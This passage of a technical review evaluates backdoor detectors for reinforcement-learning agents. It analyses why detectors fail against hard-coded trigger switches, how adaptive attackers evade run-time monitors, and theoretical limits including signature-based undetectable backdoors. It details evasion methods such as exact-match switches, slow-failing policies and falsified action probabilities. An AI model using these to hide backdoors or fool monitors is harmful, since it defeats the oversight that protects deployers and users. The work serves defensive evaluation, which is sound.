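This makes sense for Neural Cleanse. Gradients through the clean network contain no information about a trigger that only the if-then rule recognises, and the network's neurons do not respond to the trigger in any special way. But Neural Cleanse is the one method Guo and Huang did not run on hard-coded agents, so their scores do not test this part of the explanation.

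B3D took its place. B3D, SCALE-UP and PolicyCleanse all work without access to the agent's parameters, so apart from chance variation, they must give the same scores to agents that behave identically. SCALE-UP and PolicyCleanse did worse on the hard-coded agents, which implies that these agents behaved differently from the learned ones, unless the test code gave the defences information beyond the agents' behaviour.

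The label "optimisation-based" does not distinguish the defences that succeeded from those that failed either. Guo and Huang apply it to STRIP and SCALE-UP, but neither optimises anything. PolicyGuard, which fits its statistical model by optimisation, kept its score. A defender can also search for a trigger that the attacker wrote by hand without optimisation, as long as the defender can tell from the agent's responses when the search is getting closer.

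### A smaller activation set

STRIP, SCALE-UP, B3D and PolicyCleanse test the agent on inputs that the attacker did not choose, such as a blended picture or an invented sequence of moves, so they work only if the backdoor responds to those inputs. PolicyGuard and SHINE, as Guo and Huang ran them, score the agent's behaviour when the attacker shows the real trigger. A hard-coded backdoor that activates on very few inputs would therefore defeat the first four methods and leave the other two unaffected, which matches the results.

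A hard-coded backdoor can respond to far fewer inputs than a learned one. A 3×3 patch with 256 shades of grey has $256^9$, or about $4.7\times10^{21}$, possible patterns, and a switch that compares exact values accepts only one of them, while a trained network usually responds to many. In tests by Chen and colleagues, about one random sequence in 1,100 set off the learned backdoors in ant agents. A hard-coded switch that required each of an ant's eight motor commands to fall within a window one-tenth as wide as its range would accept a random action with probability $10^{-8}$ at a single step.

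Sumo may be the clearest case. PolicyCleanse's score there fell from 0.708 with learned backdoors to 0.503 with hard-coded ones. If the learned agents collapsed against almost any unusual opponent, as Guo and colleagues' agents did, PolicyCleanse could exploit that weakness without getting close to the real trigger. A hard-coded agent would have the same weakness only if its clean policy did.

If the activation set is the cause, the four defences should regain most of the performance they lost when tested against a hard-coded switch that accepts as wide a range of inputs as the learned backdoor. The evaluator has to loosen the switch in a way that suits each defence. A switch that accepts any seven correct pixels out of nine would help B3D's search, but not SCALE-UP, which brightens the image and so changes nearly all the pixels at once. For SCALE-UP, the switch should compare the pixels'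 relative brightness. For PolicyCleanse, it should accept opponent moves that differ from the trigger by about as much as the sequences that activate the learned backdoor.

### What SCALE-UP's score suggests about the fail policy

SCALE-UP should perform worse against an exact switch than the table shows. Brightening turns the switch off, so the clean policy responds to the brightened copies and usually chooses a different action from the attacker's. Since SCALE-UP treats a changed action as benign, triggered steps should look less suspicious than benign ones.

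If five brightened copies each independently lead to the original action with probability 0.6 on benign steps and 1/6 on triggered steps, the AUROC is about 0.07. A defender who noticed this could reverse the score to get an excellent detector. The reported average is 0.476, which fits an exact switch only if brightening changes a clean agent's action almost as often as choosing at random would.

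The expected score depends on which policy responds to the brightened copies of a triggered screen:

| Policy that responds | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|
| Clean policy, because the switch has turned off | Well below 0.5 |
| Fail policy that always takes the same action | Well above 0.5 |
| Fail policy that plays badly but reacts to the screen | About 0.5 |

The last row fits the reported score without any special assumption about the clean agent. An ordinary network trained to lose would change its action under brightening about as often as one trained to win. This explanation requires the switch to have stayed on, either because the brightened input still triggered it or because the program kept the fail policy active once it had started. SCALE-UP would then have failed because the hard-coded backdoor used a more varied policy, whereas the learned one taught a single target action, and not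 because of the activation set.

The evaluator can decide between these possibilities by logging which policy chose the action for each altered picture, then repeating the test with a fail policy that always takes the learned agent's target action. The evaluator can also use the log to check for a coding error in which the test program sent the pictures straight to the clean network. That error would bypass the switch and by itself produce a score near 0.5.

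### Which probabilities STRIP read

STRIP has a further problem because it relies on action probabilities. A hard-coded agent can contain two networks, and Guo and Huang do not specify which one STRIP read. If the fail policy is a single line of code, it produces no probabilities, so the evaluator has to invent them.

| Source of the probabilities | Exact switch | Switch that survives blending |
|---|---|---|
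| Fixed action with probability 1 | About 0.5 | Close to 1 |
| Fail network, whenever it is acting | About 0.5 | Depends on how much the fail network's answers vary |
| Clean network at all times | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

With an exact switch, the source makes little difference, because the clean network processes the blends of both triggered and benign screens. STRIP's reported 0.482 is consistent with every cell in the middle column, with the clean network in the last row, and possibly with a fail network whose outputs vary. Running all six combinations would show whether STRIP lost its signal because blending destroyed the trigger or because it used the wrong network's outputs.

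All six Atari scores for STRIP and SCALE-UP against hard-coded backdoors are below 0.5, and the lowest is 0.462. This may be another effect of timing, since a clean agent may respond differently to altered pictures early in a game, when most of the backdoored steps occur.

The learned scores could also be too high for a reason unrelated to the trigger. A network that has learned two behaviours may respond to blended images differently from an ordinary network, even when the trigger is absent. If the benign steps came from clean agents and the backdoored steps from backdoored ones, STRIP could have earned part of its 0.900 by telling the two networks apart. A hard-coded agent with an exact switch would remove that advantage, because its outputs on the blended images come from an ordinary clean network. Scoring the learned agent's triggered steps against its own untriggered steps would test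 this. If STRIP's AUROC drops a lot, hard-coding caused less of the original fall than it appears to in the table.

### From Neural Cleanse to B3D

The score fell from 0.714 to 0.500 when both the backdoor and the defence changed, so the fall does not show which change mattered. B3D was not tested on the learned agents, and that test would separate the two. A score of about 0.7 would mean that hard-coding caused the fall, while about 0.5 would mean that the switch to a weaker defence caused it.

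The switch from Neural Cleanse to B3D changed two parts of the method at once, because B3D searches for the trigger without gradients and cannot compare neuron activations afterwards. Guo and Huang do not explain how they scored each step without those activations. An evaluator should therefore use one scoring rule for both methods, such as the similarity between the current screen and the reconstructed patch. Running Neural Cleanse on the learned agents with this rule would show how much of its 0.714 result depended on comparing neuron activations.

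### When a search returns nothing

B3D's AUROC was exactly 0.500 in all three Atari games. With 5,000 backdoored and 5,000 benign steps, the AUROC of a detector that scores steps at random has a standard error of about 0.006, so it would round to 0.500 in only about 7% of tests. It would do so three times in a row only about once in 3,000 tries. B3D almost certainly gave every step, or nearly every step, the same score, most likely because its search found no trigger to compare the steps with.

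PolicyCleanse's scores lie between 0.502 and 0.506. The differences from 0.5 could be noise, but the scores would also fit a method that nearly always returned nothing. A detector that flags a share $f$ of the backdoored steps and no benign ones has an AUROC of $0.5+f/2$, so a score of 0.506 would mean that it flagged 1.2% of the backdoored steps.

Guo and Huang also used PolicyCleanse for a new task. It classifies whole agents, and they do not explain how they converted that classification into a score for each step. Even against learned backdoors it scored only 0.718, although it detected every backdoored agent in the original tests by Guo and colleagues. A low step score therefore does not mean that it would fail to identify a backdoored agent.

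A scorer built on a trigger search can fail because the search finds nothing, because the search finds something other than the real trigger, or because the scorer cannot recognise the trigger during play. To separate these failures, the evaluator can record whether each search returned a candidate and whether that candidate activates the switch, then give the scorer the attacker's real trigger. If the AUROC rises to nearly 1, the scoring works and the search caused the failure. If it stays near 0.5, the scoring fails and a better search would not help. The evaluator should also vary the search budget, which Guo and Huang do not report for either method.

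Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.5 can affect a user very differently. One that gives every step the same low score never interrupts the agent, while one that gives random scores raises false alarms throughout the game. When a search finds nothing, the evaluator should report that outcome separately, along with the number of distinct scores the detector produced.

### Why PolicyGuard and SHINE may have kept their scores

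Guo and Huang conclude that defences that model whole trajectories are more robust. PolicyGuard and SHINE may instead be partly detecting the trigger itself. Both receive the screen as well as the action, and the patch is on the screen whether the backdoor is learned or hard-coded. In the MuJoCo games, their input includes the opponent's strange movements. A detector that reacted only to the trigger's appearance would do equally well against both implementations.

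To check this, the evaluator can build a detector that ignores the agent completely. The size of what the Provable Defense filter of Bharti and colleagues removes from each observation can serve as a suspicion score:

$$\lVert s-UU^{\top}s\rVert$$

Here $s$ is the observation and $UU^{\top}s$ is its filtered version. For the same screens, this score is the same however the attacker built the backdoor. If the score reaches an AUROC of about 0.86 on Guo and Huang's Atari test, PolicyGuard's stability there is little evidence that it can recognise harmful actions. If the score does much worse, PolicyGuard must also be using other information. Testing a clean agent with the same trigger would then show whether that information is the agent's response.

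SHINE's scores warrant extra caution because Guo and Huang modified Yuan and colleagues' method, and Chen and colleagues could not reproduce the method's published repair results.

### Missing defences and replications

Guo and Huang left out BIRD, Provable Defense and Plan2Cleanse. BIRD requires the agent's value network. They excluded Provable Defense because it handles only pixel triggers, but the same is true of STRIP, SCALE-UP and Neural Cleanse, which they included. A better reason to exclude it is that it does not produce a detection score, although the formula above would give one.

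They call Plan2Cleanse impractical and object that it needs future steps. But they could have adapted it in the same way as PolicyCleanse, and it would have been a useful addition, since it found far more triggers in most of the tests on learned backdoors. Chen and colleagues did not test any hard-coded agents, so nobody seems to have published a result for their method in this setting.

BehaviorGuard is also missing from the comparison, and Yu and colleagues did not test it on hard-coded agents either.

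As of early October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated PolicyGuard's results. A replication could start by running B3D on the learned agents and SCALE-UP with a log of the switch, because neither requires new training if the original agents are available.

An evaluator should also measure whether altering the input disables the backdoor, since detection scores don't measure this. Suppose the program adds −1, 0 or +1 to the grey level of every pixel, each with equal probability. This would probably not affect a clean agent, but all nine pixels of the trigger would keep their exact values in only one of every $3^9=19{,}683$ screens on average. The noise would therefore almost completely disable a backdoor that requires an exact match, even if STRIP and SCALE-UP could not detect that backdoor. An attacker could avoid this by making the backdoor tolerate small errors in the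 patch.

### What the ranking supports

Guo and Huang's results are good evidence that the versions of STRIP, SCALE-UP, B3D and PolicyCleanse they ran could not identify backdoored steps in these hard-coded agents. Scores fall by 0.2 to 0.4 when the backdoor is hard-coded rather than learned, too much for ordinary sampling error to explain. These methods' scores on learned backdoors are therefore not a reliable guide for a user who cannot rule out a hard-coded one.

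PolicyGuard's lead over SHINE is less certain. It is ahead in all seven hard-coded tests, but by only 0.023 in Space Invaders and 0.024 on ants, compared with 0.108 on humanoids in Run to Goal. The number of agents is unknown, so the small gaps could disappear in another sample. Still, because PolicyGuard leads in every game, it likely has a real advantage, at least over this version of SHINE.

Guo and Huang report only the AUROC for PolicyGuard against hard-coded backdoors, so we can't tell from these scores how many false alarms it would raise. The only false positive rates in the paper are for the learned attack Q-Inception, at about 10% of benign steps, although the lay summary on the conference website describes false alarms as rare.

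The best defence for a buyer depends on how the supplier delivers the agent. A supplier who runs the agent behind an API can use either a learned or a hard-coded backdoor, so the relevant score is the lower of a defence's two. For pixel triggers, that is 0.856 for PolicyGuard, 0.819 for SHINE and 0.482 for STRIP. A buyer who receives readable code and a single network can check directly for a hard-coded switch and read the action probabilities. If there is no switch, STRIP's 0.900 against learned patches is more relevant, and replacing STRIP with PolicyGuard because of the hard-coded results could weaken that buyer's protection.

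## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Guo and Huang did not design the backdoors in their main comparison to escape detection. A real supplier can read about a defence before building the backdoor, then run a copy of the defence on the finished agent before selling the agent. Scores against a fixed attack therefore measure how well a defence catches an attacker who has never heard of it, who is usually the easiest to catch.

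### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

The argument comes from research on image classifiers, where attackers make small changes to a picture so that the network misclassifies it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who has full knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can build a new attack against the changed version.

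By 2020, nearly all new defences against adversarial examples came with an adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an older defence without adapting it to the new one. Other tests optimised a quantity that did not closely match the attack's goal, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

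The problem persists in defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of these defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tailored to each defence and given large computing budgets succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The more than 500 participants in a contest run for the study beat the defences in every scenario, while fixed attacks succeeded in none. The paper cites earlier work that found a similar pattern for backdoor defences.

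*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), a privacy paper, uses AUROC to measure how well an attacker can tell whether particular data were used in training. The defender wants a score of 0.5. One defence reduced it to 0.548 against a fixed attack, but an adapted attack brought it back up to 0.694. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that the leading run-time defence against attackers who repeatedly query an image classifier was still vulnerable to adaptive tactics.

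None of these defences was used to protect reinforcement learning agents, so the numbers don't apply to them. An attacker who plants a backdoor has to commit to an agent before the buyer sets up the defence, which may make adapting harder. But the attacker also controls much more, including the trigger, the harmful behaviour and sometimes the whole program.

### PolicyGuard's adaptive tests

Guo and Huang ran two adaptive tests. In the first, they let the attacker use PolicyGuard's statistical model to choose less conspicuous harmful actions. In Run to Goal with humanoids and You Shall Not Pass, they added noise to the victim's normal actions until the suspicion score matched the benign average of about 0.035. They then trained an agent to take these actions after a random trigger sequence.

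The trigger had no effect at the usual poisoning rate of 20%, and the backdoor still failed at rates up to 40%. Above 40% the backdoor began to work, but the agent won fewer ordinary games and its suspicion score after the trigger rose well above the benign level. Guo and Huang conclude that an attacker cannot achieve an effective backdoor, good normal play and a low suspicion score at the same time.

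This conclusion depends on the difficulty of training. The network could not learn the altered actions without damaging its normal play, but a hard-coded agent does not have to learn them. Its switch outputs the altered actions exactly as the attacker chose them, and its clean policy plays as well as before. The high scores above 40% don't establish the conclusion either. The attacker had picked actions that scored 0.035, so the trained agent was probably no longer producing them, or the score rose because Guo and Huang had refitted the model by then.

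It is unclear whether the altered actions do any harm, because Guo and Huang do not report how often an agent loses when it takes them. They could have measured this without training anything. If the agent rarely loses, PolicyGuard has forced the attacker into harmless behaviour, which would be a much stronger result than the one they claim. If it often loses, a hard-coded backdoor could get past the monitor. They report no adaptive test of a hard-coded backdoor, even though they present hard-coding as the practical threat.

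An attacker also doesn't need to match the benign average, because at a false positive rate of 10%, a score can be well above average without raising an alarm. The attacker's aim is to cause harm without raising an alarm, and the test should use that as its objective. Otherwise the test has the same problem that Tramèr and colleagues found in tests of image classifiers.

In the second test, Guo and Huang adapted the patch instead of the actions. They chose one fixed harmful action at random, optimised the patch's pixels to keep the suspicion score low, trained a backdoored Breakout agent with that patch, and refitted PolicyGuard. Its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.869 for a random patch.

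They suggest two reasons why it stayed so high. The optimised patch may have been fitted too closely to the first model to fool the refitted one, and harmful actions change the screens that follow, which a patch cannot hide. The second effect has little time to develop if this test used the same four steps as the main comparison, because on the first triggered step the harmful action has not changed anything yet.

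Refitting the model is realistic, because the buyer fits PolicyGuard after the supplier delivers the agent. But the supplier can also fit copies in advance, so the evaluator should let the attacker prepare against several separately fitted copies and hold out another for the final test.

The result covers one game, and Guo and Huang do not report how many agents they used or how well the backdoor still worked. But it seems more likely than the first result to apply to hard-coded agents, because a switch that triggered the same single action in response to the same patch would produce nearly the same record for the monitor.

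### What escaping PolicyCleanse cost

Guo and colleagues let the attacker run PolicyCleanse while building the agent. PolicyCleanse looks for a sharp fall in the agent's rewards, so they made the fail policy lose more slowly and searched for the most damaging version that PolicyCleanse still missed. The search took 10 to 13 rounds, and the resulting agents escaped detection in all four games.

Evading the defence weakened the attack. Its success fell by more than 19.6% in each game, and the agents took longer to fail, with a slowdown of 14% to 59%. In Run to Goal with ants, You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, the triggered agents failed about as rarely as benign ones. Guo and colleagues therefore doubt that an attacker would evade the defence this way, though they list sensitivity to adaptive attacks among the method's limitations. They used only one agent per game.

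This result is more useful than a failed attack because it shows how much harm the attacker had to give up. But part of that reduction may also come from training. Guo and colleagues suggest that a network with limited memory has trouble imitating a slow loss, since it may forget the trigger before the loss is complete. A hard-coded agent can record the trigger in a variable, so its only disadvantage would be the slower loss itself. It may not even need to lose slowly, because PolicyCleanse scored 0.503 against ordinary hard-coded agents that were not designed to evade detection, which suggests that an exact switch is in effect already an adaptive attack on trigger search.

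### An attack designed against somebody else's defence

Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work. They did test BehaviorGuard against three attacks that they call advanced, and measured the share of the lost performance that each defence restored, where 1 means full recovery:

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered rewards kept within normal limits | 0.641 | 0.722 | 1.090 |
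| Sequential trigger, one agent | 0.737 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Sequential trigger, cooperating agents | 0.817 | 0.840 | 0.953 |

These attacks avoid unusual rewards or use triggers that are hard to reconstruct. That makes them effective against BIRD and SHINE, which depend on rewards and reconstruction, but BehaviorGuard uses neither. The table is fair evidence that BehaviorGuard works against attacks that weaken other defences, but it is not an adaptive test of BehaviorGuard, because an adaptive attack would have to target the action probabilities. An attacker who runs the agent behind an API might not need to change the agent's behaviour to do this, since the server can report false probabilities.

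### A limit on every run-time monitor

However good a monitor is, it cannot separate two kinds of behaviour that look the same. The total variation distance measures how different they are. Let $P$ be the distribution of what the monitor sees in benign play and $Q$ the distribution after the trigger. The distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to the same event:

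$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,\lvert Q(A)-P(A)\rvert$$

An alarm is one such event. Its probability under $Q$ is the true positive rate and its probability under $P$ is the false positive rate, so

$$\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Consider a benign game and a triggered game running side by side, matched so that they agree as often as possible. Suppose that after any shared history, the distributions of what the monitor sees next are at most 0.05 apart. The two games then separate with probability at most 0.05 at each step, and their records are identical until they separate. The chance that they separate within four steps is at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, so a monitor with a 5% false positive rate can detect at most 5% + 20% = 25% of attacks in that time.

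The table gives the highest possible detection rate at 5% false positives, for different distances per step:

| Steps seen | 0.01 per step | 0.05 per step | 0.10 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| 4 | 9% | 25% | 45% |
| 7 | 12% | 40% | 75% |
| 10 | 15% | 55% | 100% |

(Adding the steps slightly overstates the limit. The exact chance of separating within four steps is at most $1-0.95^4$, or 18.5%, which lowers the 25% to 23.5%.)

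There is a matching limit on the AUROC, which cannot exceed $\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$. For a distance of 0.20, that is 0.68.

The fixed attacks in published tests are far from this situation. PolicyGuard's recall of 0.753 and false positive rate of 0.101 against Q-Inception in Pong imply a distance of at least 0.652 between the backdoored and benign steps in that test. Results at such a large distance give little idea of how the monitor would handle an attack with a smaller one.

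The distance covers everything the monitor observes, including the trigger. If a patch never appears in benign play, the distance is 1 from the first step, even if the agent's actions do not change. The limit is therefore most informative for a monitor that observes only actions, or for comparing a backdoored agent with a clean one that faces the same trigger. Real monitors will usually do worse than the limit, because reaching it requires knowing both distributions.

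### Less detectable behaviour does less harm

If the record includes the full state of the game, it also shows whether the agent failed, so the same distance limits how much the trigger can raise the chance of failure. With a distance of 0.20 over four steps, the trigger can raise the chance of failing within those steps by at most 20 percentage points.

The limit can be much tighter when failure takes several bad moves. Suppose the agent fails only after seven consecutive moves that a clean agent would never make. If the triggered agent's behaviour differs by at most 0.05 at each step, the chance of seven such moves in a row starting at any given step is at most $0.05^7$, which is less than one in a billion. But in Pong, a single wrong move as the ball arrives can lose a point, and an agent with the same 0.05 difference could make that move 5% of the time. The trade-off between harm and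 detection depends on the game, so an evaluator has to measure it in each one.

The trade-off also depends on what information the monitor leaves out. BehaviorGuard does not use the state of the game, so in the two-action version of Pong a move that would lose the point looked normal. An attack can therefore be very harmful while staying close to benign play in the only data the monitor uses.

Small differences add up over a long game, which helps both the attacker and the defender. At 0.05 per step, the limit rules nothing out after a few dozen steps, so the agent could do serious damage, but a monitor that accumulated evidence could also catch it. A four-step test is too short to show which would happen first.

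### Backdoors that no feasible search can find

Trigger search has a different limit, because an attacker can make the trigger impossible to find without changing the harmful behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how a supplier can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that a program can check without the key. The backdoor activates only for inputs with a valid signature.

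Cryptographers commonly assume that nobody can forge signatures in a feasible amount of time. If that is true, a defender limited to queries cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree, and more seeds or a better search method would not help. The earlier example with nine coloured squares had about 10 million patterns, which a determined defender could try one by one, but cryptographers choose signatures so that no realistic amount of computing is enough to forge one.

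Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a defender who has seen backdoored inputs cannot make a new one. A defence like SHINE, which learns from games the agent has lost, might recognise a trigger it had seen but could not use it to work out the next one.

The proof covers supervised classifiers, which handle one input at a time, but not agents that act over many steps. The argument probably extends to a hard-coded agent, though. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) places the signature check in a separate block next to an ordinary classifier, much like the switch in a hard-coded agent. To trigger such an agent by playing against it in a simulator, a defender would have to produce a valid signature. This reasoning holds only if the simulator runs in a reasonable time and the trigger has room for a signature. A screen image has plenty of room, while an opponent's body movements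 have much less.

A defender who can read the agent's code would see a signature check written in it. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from a defender who has the network's weights and training data. These results rely on further assumptions about hard mathematical problems and apply to two types of simple network, so they do not show that a supplier could hide a backdoor this way in the deeper networks that play Atari games.

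None of this hides the harmful behaviour once the attacker uses the trigger, so a run-time monitor may still work. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. One is to add random noise to every input, but the defender has to know roughly how much the attacker changes the input, and an attacker who knows the noise can prepare for it. Another is to make the supplier prove that it trained the agent correctly. This suits a supplier that only rents out computing power better than one that also designs the agent.

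A search that finds nothing therefore does not prove that an agent behind an API is clean. The evaluator's report should state the search budget and the size of the activation sets that the search could find within that budget. There is little point in searching for a signature-based backdoor, because evaluators already know the search will find nothing.

### A game between attacker and defender

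Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when detection is possible at run time, once the trigger is in front of the defender. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function that answers each input with 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
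3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger is an ordinary input, so its appearance doesn't help the defender, who can judge only the function's answer. The trigger must be drawn at random, because if the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could be so alike in structure that no defender could tell them apart.

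With unlimited computing time, the best success rate that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

Here $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the class of functions is by the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. $\Theta$ means that the formula holds up to a constant factor for large $d$. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the defender is wrong about one time in a thousand, up to that constant factor. If the backdoor changes one answer in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing.

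The defender learns from a small sample of the function's answers, predicts the answer to the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the real answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. The samples have to be small so that they are unlikely to include inputs whose answers the backdoor has changed.

A small activation set makes a trigger search harder, but here it makes detection easier, because the function's other outputs more reliably predict what the original would have done. PolicyGuard and BehaviorGuard rely on a similar idea when they learn from clean play. PolicyGuard kept its score when Guo and Huang hard-coded the backdoor, which is at least consistent with the theorem, although the theorem does not apply to their test.

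The results differ when computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a class of functions is efficiently learnable, then it also has an efficient defence. But for general programs of moderate size, they show under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence works reliably, because the attacker can scramble the program so that reading it does not help the defender.

The game assumes a single input of fixed length and only two answers. One could treat the whole history of a Pong game as the input, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so the original and backdoored agents would produce different distributions of histories. The game uses one distribution for both. Real attackers also choose their own triggers, unlike the attacker in the game. The defender in the game can read the function's full description, which a buyer who only has API access cannot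 do, although the voting method needs only examples of the answers. Christiano and colleagues point to concurrent work by Goldwasser and others on run-time defences with black-box access, which provides efficient methods for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. Such functions are much simpler than a policy for a video game.

### Running an adaptive test

The theory does not predict how well a particular monitor will do in a particular game, so the evaluator still has to attack the monitor. The evaluator first settles every detail of the defence, including the alarm threshold and what happens after an alarm. The attacker then gets the method, the code and enough clean play to fit copies of the detector. Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker a large computing budget, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how much effort it takes to beat.

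A hard-coded agent is the best place to start. The evaluator can change its fail policy without retraining, and if an attack fails, the cause cannot be that a network did not learn its backdoor. If an attack succeeds, training a learned version will show whether the difficulty of training offers any extra protection.

The evaluator should report harm and detection together, because an attack that evades the monitor but does no harm has not succeeded. Suppose one attack lowers the agent's win rate by 40 percentage points, and the monitor stops 90% of attempts. A less obvious attack lowers it by 15 points, and the monitor stops 20%. If a stopped attempt does no harm, the first attack lowers the win rate by an average of 4 points per attempt and the second by 12. A test that used only the first attack would therefore report a third of the average loss that the second can cause.

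Average success rates can also understate what an attacker gains by choosing between attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends taking the best attack for each input instead of the attack with the best average over all inputs. For backdoors, it is more natural to take the best attack for each agent, because a supplier can test several versions of an agent before shipping one. If one attack evades the defence on five of ten agents and another evades it on the other five, each has a success rate of 50%, but a supplier who tries both succeeds with all ten.

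When every attack fails, the evaluator has to check that the attacks were strong enough to test the defence. One way is to weaken the defence, for example by raising the alarm threshold until it misses half of the fixed attacks, and then run the adaptive attack again. If the adaptive attack does not beat the weakened defence more often than the fixed attacks do, the problem probably lies in the adaptive attack. The evaluator should also publish the attempts that failed. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that adaptive tests stayed weak partly because earlier papers described only the final, successful attack, so other researchers could not learn how to find one.
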